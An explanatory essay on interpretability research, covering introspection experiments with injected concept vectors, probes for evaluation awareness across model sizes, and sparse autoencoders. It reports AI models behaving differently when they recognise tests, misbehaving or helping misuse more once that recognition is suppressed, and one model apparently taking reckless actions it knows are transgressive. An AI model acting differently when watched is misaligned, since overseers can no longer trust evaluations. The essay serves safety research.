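In October 2025, Anthropic published experiments on whether its Claude models can report on their own internal states. Asking them isn't enough, because models learn from human writing how people describe their thoughts and can produce a plausible description unconnected to their activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore put a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it:

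1. Record the activations at one layer after the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a vector *v* that represents bread.
2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While the model processes the question and answers, change the activations at that layer from *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
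4. Have another language model judge whether the answer reports an injected thought and names the right concept.

The model has to report the injection before it mentions the concept. Otherwise it could infer the injection from its own output, for example from repeated mentions of bread.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The model didn't say yes any more often, so the vectors don't simply push it towards agreement. Random vectors were less effective, and the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials even at four times the strength.

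Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best at detecting injections. Among the others, success didn't closely follow capability. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened, and none did better than chance overall. Some older Claude models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals. The ability therefore seems to depend on training after the base stage as well as on capability.

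Another experiment tested whether a model can tell what it meant to say. Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the activations from before the forced word, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. This injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1, while detecting injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through. The two abilities probably use different mechanisms, so an explanation of one might not cover the other even within a single model.

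### Early forms in smaller models

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) looked for this ability in six open models with 1 to 26 billion weights. They first found that the yes-or-no question doesn't work on small models. In an 8-billion-weight Llama, an injection made "yes" more likely, but it had almost exactly the same effect when the question was whether the Moon is made of green cheese (the correlation was 0.999). Lindsey's test had passed this check on Claude, so the measurement seems valid on a strong model but is invalid on this weaker one.

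The researchers replaced the yes-or-no question with one that a general bias towards "yes" wouldn't help the model answer. They showed the model several numbered sentences, injected a concept into its activations for one of them, and asked it which sentence that was.

| Model | Five sentences, best layer and strength (guessing: 20%) | Ten sentences, average over layers and strengths (guessing: 10%) |
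|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 20% or less | 9.6% |
| Llama 3B | about 65% | 14.4% |
| Llama 8B | about 88% | 16.8% |

The first column suggests that the ability appears between 1 and 3 billion weights and then grows. The second is much less impressive, because most layers and strengths gave results near chance. (Elsewhere the paper gives 100% for both larger models at their best setting with ten sentences, so the exact figures need some caution.)

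Training on this task raised the smallest model's average from 9.6% to 60.6%. Its average on a related task, judging which of two injections was stronger, rose from 30.2% to 52.2% with one version of the training. The authors count this as generalisation, but guessing would score 50%. At the best layer and strength, the trained model got every case right on both tasks. A model with 1 billion weights can therefore have the ability, although ordinary training doesn't produce it at that size.

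Whether a model shows such a behaviour also depends on its stage of training. Macar and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that the base version of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished version almost never reported one falsely, and it detected some real ones. In OLMo, whose developers publish snapshots from each stage of training, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Training on example responses alone did not produce it.

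The team also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. One group of features, the gates, promotes the default answer "no". Features in earlier layers respond to unusual changes in the activations and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these suppress mostly the same gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

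A model that fails the test may still have the ability in a suppressed form. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers denied that injections had occurred, even though its middle layers carried clear signs of detecting them. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

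#### Is it the same ability?

These results are evidence against sudden emergence only if the small models' ability is an early form of what Opus 4.1 does. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the test measures introspection. In the original design, "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh et al. added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish injections from odd prompts. The models may detect anomalies in general and have no specific knowledge of their own states.

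*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a compatible result in large open models, which could detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify the injected concept. *Introspection or entropy?* tests 14 open models and traces changes in their yes-or-no preferences to their confidence before the injection.

Opus 4.1 might also have only an anomaly detector, in which case the small models would be good evidence about it. Lindsey did find that Claude models can report an injected word and still copy out the sentence they are reading, so they don't completely confuse injections with text. But Singh and colleagues used a different test, which they couldn't run on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. It is hard to establish whether a small model has an early form of a strong model's ability without also examining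 the strong model.

### Recognising a test, from small models to large

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A common way to look for it uses a probe, a direction in the model's activations:

*v* = average activations on test-like prompts − average on prompts from ordinary use

A new prompt's score is *h* · *v*, where *h* is the model's activation vector. Researchers judge the probe by the chance that it ranks a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

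Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied such probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. They reported that the signal grows with model size following a power law, which would allow forecasts for larger models. But they left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit this pattern, because of concerns that those models had seen test questions in training. They also used each model's best layer, which could raise larger models' scores slightly by chance because they usually have more layers to choose from.

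In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the experiment with more model sizes from each family, including Qwen, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Probe score | Position of best layer (0% = first, 100% = last) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
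| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |

The smooth curve disappears. The signal rises and falls with model size in Qwen and falls steadily in Gemma. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions. In both families, the best layer is near the end of the small models but much earlier in the largest.

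A 1-billion-parameter model had the highest probe score, but did no better than chance when asked whether a prompt was a test. A probe can pick up any difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their layout, whether or not the model uses it. These scores are therefore good evidence that small models carry information that could identify a test, but weak evidence that they recognise tests in the sense that worries developers.

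Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six models with 7 to 49 billion weights. A probe could separate tests from ordinary conversations in all six, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce such signs. In OLMo, the internal difference was present in the base model and became clearer after training on example responses. Adding the probe's direction to the activations did make models mention tests more often.

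#### The same behaviour for different reasons

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion weights to decide whether a prompt was a test and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, more than 90% of the reasons concerned surface features, such as multiple-choice options or obviously made-up names. At around 12 billion weights, only about 60% of the reasons concerned surface features, and roughly 35% concerned the purpose of the prompt or its resemblance to a known benchmark.

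A model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer, so the researchers also estimated how much each token contributed. In the smaller Phi-3 model, the top 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger one. This fits a change from relying on a few telltale tokens to using the whole prompt.

A correct explanation of a weak model could do harm if developers apply it to a capable one. A developer might learn that a 1-billion-parameter model recognises tests by their format, remove that formatting, and conclude that a larger model will no longer notice. In Singh and Chaudhary's experiments, rewriting the prompts changed the answer from "test" to "real use" in 46.5% of cases for the smallest Gemma and 40.5% for the largest. Changing the activations did so in 17.5% of cases for the smallest and 39.0% for the largest. Someone who had tried both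 methods only on the smallest model would probably have stopped changing activations, although this worked more than twice as often on the largest.

These studies found the internal signal in models with fewer than a billion weights, and they make a sharp threshold for it unlikely. They don't show whether there is a sharp threshold for the behaviour itself, in which a model recognises a realistic test unprompted and acts differently because of it.

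### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Models' ability to recognise tests became a practical problem in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests, apparently because it was much better than earlier models at recognising them. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recounts this in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

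Anthropic examined the model's activations and reported in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* that the internal recognition of tests had become more prominent during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the features that grew included one for "fake or suspicious content", and they were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Nanda points out that a very simple method also worked. Researchers subtracted the difference between the model's activations on a prompt describing a test and those on a prompt describing a real conversation.

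This experiment on a strong model provided causal evidence that studying a small one could not have. However, the features accounted for only a small part of the variation in whether the model misbehaved, and with them suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic didn't know the mechanism, and noted that it need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

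Anthropic has run this kind of check on later models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that suppressing test recognition made that model modestly more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic's innocent explanation was that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, including by real users. Suppressing that step would then make the model behave worse than it does in ordinary use. Mowshowitz thought this explanation should be fairly easy to check.

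*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal measures indicated awareness of being tested in about 29% of the audit's scenarios. Suppressing this awareness increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

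### Dictionary learning, from toy models to Claude

Findings about weak models don't cover behaviours that only capable models show, but a method for finding features that was tested on a weak model may still work on a capable one whose features nobody has seen before. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), is the best example of a method that moved from tiny models to commercial ones.

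It began with a question about whether superposition was possible. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained toy networks to squeeze a list of artificial features *x* into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

*h* = *Wx*, then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

When many features were active at once, the networks kept only the most important ones. When each feature was rarely active, they used superposition, storing more features than they had dimensions, which caused some interference. The researchers knew the true features because they had made them. The result showed that networks can use superposition, but it did not establish whether language models do.

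In October 2023, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer (Transformer Circuits Thread). The layer had 512 neurons, and the main dictionary had 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. The transformer was a real language model, though a very weak one, and there was no known list of features to check the results against.

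In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. Others concerned deception, flattery and insecure code, and would have no apparent use in a one-layer transformer. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model claim to be the bridge, so the features could affect its behaviour.

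In 2025, Anthropic connected features into circuits, using cross-layer transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". The researchers said they got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In each new model, the method found things that the previous model could not have contained, which is a good reply to the silence objection. But success on one model didn't guarantee success on the next, so researchers had to test the method again each time. Its explanations also remained incomplete, as the large loss of performance from GPT-4's SAE shows.

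#### Back to one layer

Anthropic has since returned to a very small model to study a problem it found in a large one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of the calculated connections between features in Haiku were never used across millions of tokens. The researchers suspected that these connections were accidents of superposition, but had no direct evidence.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests this idea on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The researchers rewrote it in terms of direct connections between readable parts, such as tokens, positions, features and outputs. This produced about 331 million "virtual weights". They measured each one's helpfulness as

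loss without the connection − loss with it

A negative value means that the connection makes predictions worse. When the model has reached "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest connection from that token favours "utions". This connection can only make predictions worse, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection to "E", which is useful, is smaller.

Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's outputs raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the remaining helpful connections still outnumbered the original model's weights, so there were too many for a person to read, even in a model with one layer.

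The tiny model shows that large but harmful connections can form in a trained transformer. It also provides a measure that researchers can try to apply elsewhere, though the full calculation already takes a lot of compute for some kinds of connection at this size. The tiny model can't show how many of Haiku's unused connections are accidents.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, at first trying to make them better at reconstructing activations in an interpretable way. He says he learned little from this. The team learned more when it began asking what the features were useful for, and in 2025 it published negative results and gave SAEs a lower priority.

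One test was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe trained directly on the activations did better than one restricted to a few SAE features, especially on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. In his talk, Nanda says that simple probes and steering vectors beat SAEs when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but he considers SAEs "actually pretty great" for generating hypotheses when they don't know what is happening inside a model.

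Companies and researchers used these tools in 2026 in ways that broadly fit that distinction. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Claude Mythos Preview audit, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", which auditors could use as leads. According to *claude fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card, interpretability analyses of the later Claude Mythos 5 indicate awareness that some reckless actions are transgressive while the model is taking them.

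A lead still needs testing. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs didn't help an AI investigator predict which prompt changes would alter a model's behaviour. A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might be active because the model is planning to avoid suspicion, or because it is reading about someone who is. Telling these apart takes an experiment, such as suppressing the feature.

### Which models should researchers study?

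The survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes "pragmatic" from "ambitious" interpretability. Researchers who take the pragmatic approach judge work by its results on safety-related tasks. Those who take the ambitious approach aim for a complete understanding of mechanisms, and they often start with small networks because larger ones are not yet tractable.

Nanda now favours the pragmatic approach. He recommends starting from a goal that matters for future AI, such as preventing models from believing that they are being tested. Researchers then choose a measurable task on today's models that seems to track the goal, and use it to check whether their ideas work. He also allows exploration out of curiosity, but his team tries to stop after about two weeks and look for an objective test of what it has found.

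His two main arguments are that researchers can easily fool themselves without a test, and that even a true insight may be useless. Capable models also make new questions possible. He says nobody could have studied test recognition this way a year earlier, because models didn't show it clearly enough. In the case of Sonnet 4.5, he thinks subtracting one vector contributed something, while attempts at complete reverse engineering contributed nothing.

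Supporters of studying small networks reply that sciences rarely begin with their most complicated object. Mendel worked out patterns of inheritance using peas, whose traits he could isolate and count. When a small network is trained on a known formula, researchers can compare the mechanism it learned with the one it was supposed to learn, and repeat the training to see whether it learns the same mechanism again. Supporters accept that some mechanisms appear only at scale. They aim to learn what a real explanation looks like, and then find out which principles still hold in larger models.

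The best support for this case comes from errors that researchers found only because they knew the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues had created the true features themselves, so they could tell that SAEs missed most of them while still reconstructing activations well. Researchers caught a transcoder skipping a step because they had built the network by hand. The same errors could easily go unnoticed in Claude. DeepMind instead tested SAEs on a practical task, and measures of reconstruction hadn't revealed how poorly they would do.

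Finding out whether Claude recognises when it is being tested requires examining Claude itself, because a tool's reliability on small networks doesn't establish what a strong model contains. Small networks are more useful for working out how far to trust the tools used in that examination.

The Sonnet 4.5 result also depends more on earlier work with weaker models than Nanda's account suggests. Researchers had already used differences between activations to steer Llama 2, and had used similar vectors to study whether Llama 3.3 70B recognised that it was being tested. These models were capable by the standards of most interpretability research, but much less capable than Sonnet 4.5. The method transferred, although the behaviour that made it valuable was much clearer in the stronger model.

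Nanda's strategy also depends on transfer, because he uses tasks on current models as proxies for problems with future ones. A vector that suppresses test recognition today may fail on a model that recognises tests in some other way. Singh and Chaudhary found signs that how models recognise tests changes between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters.
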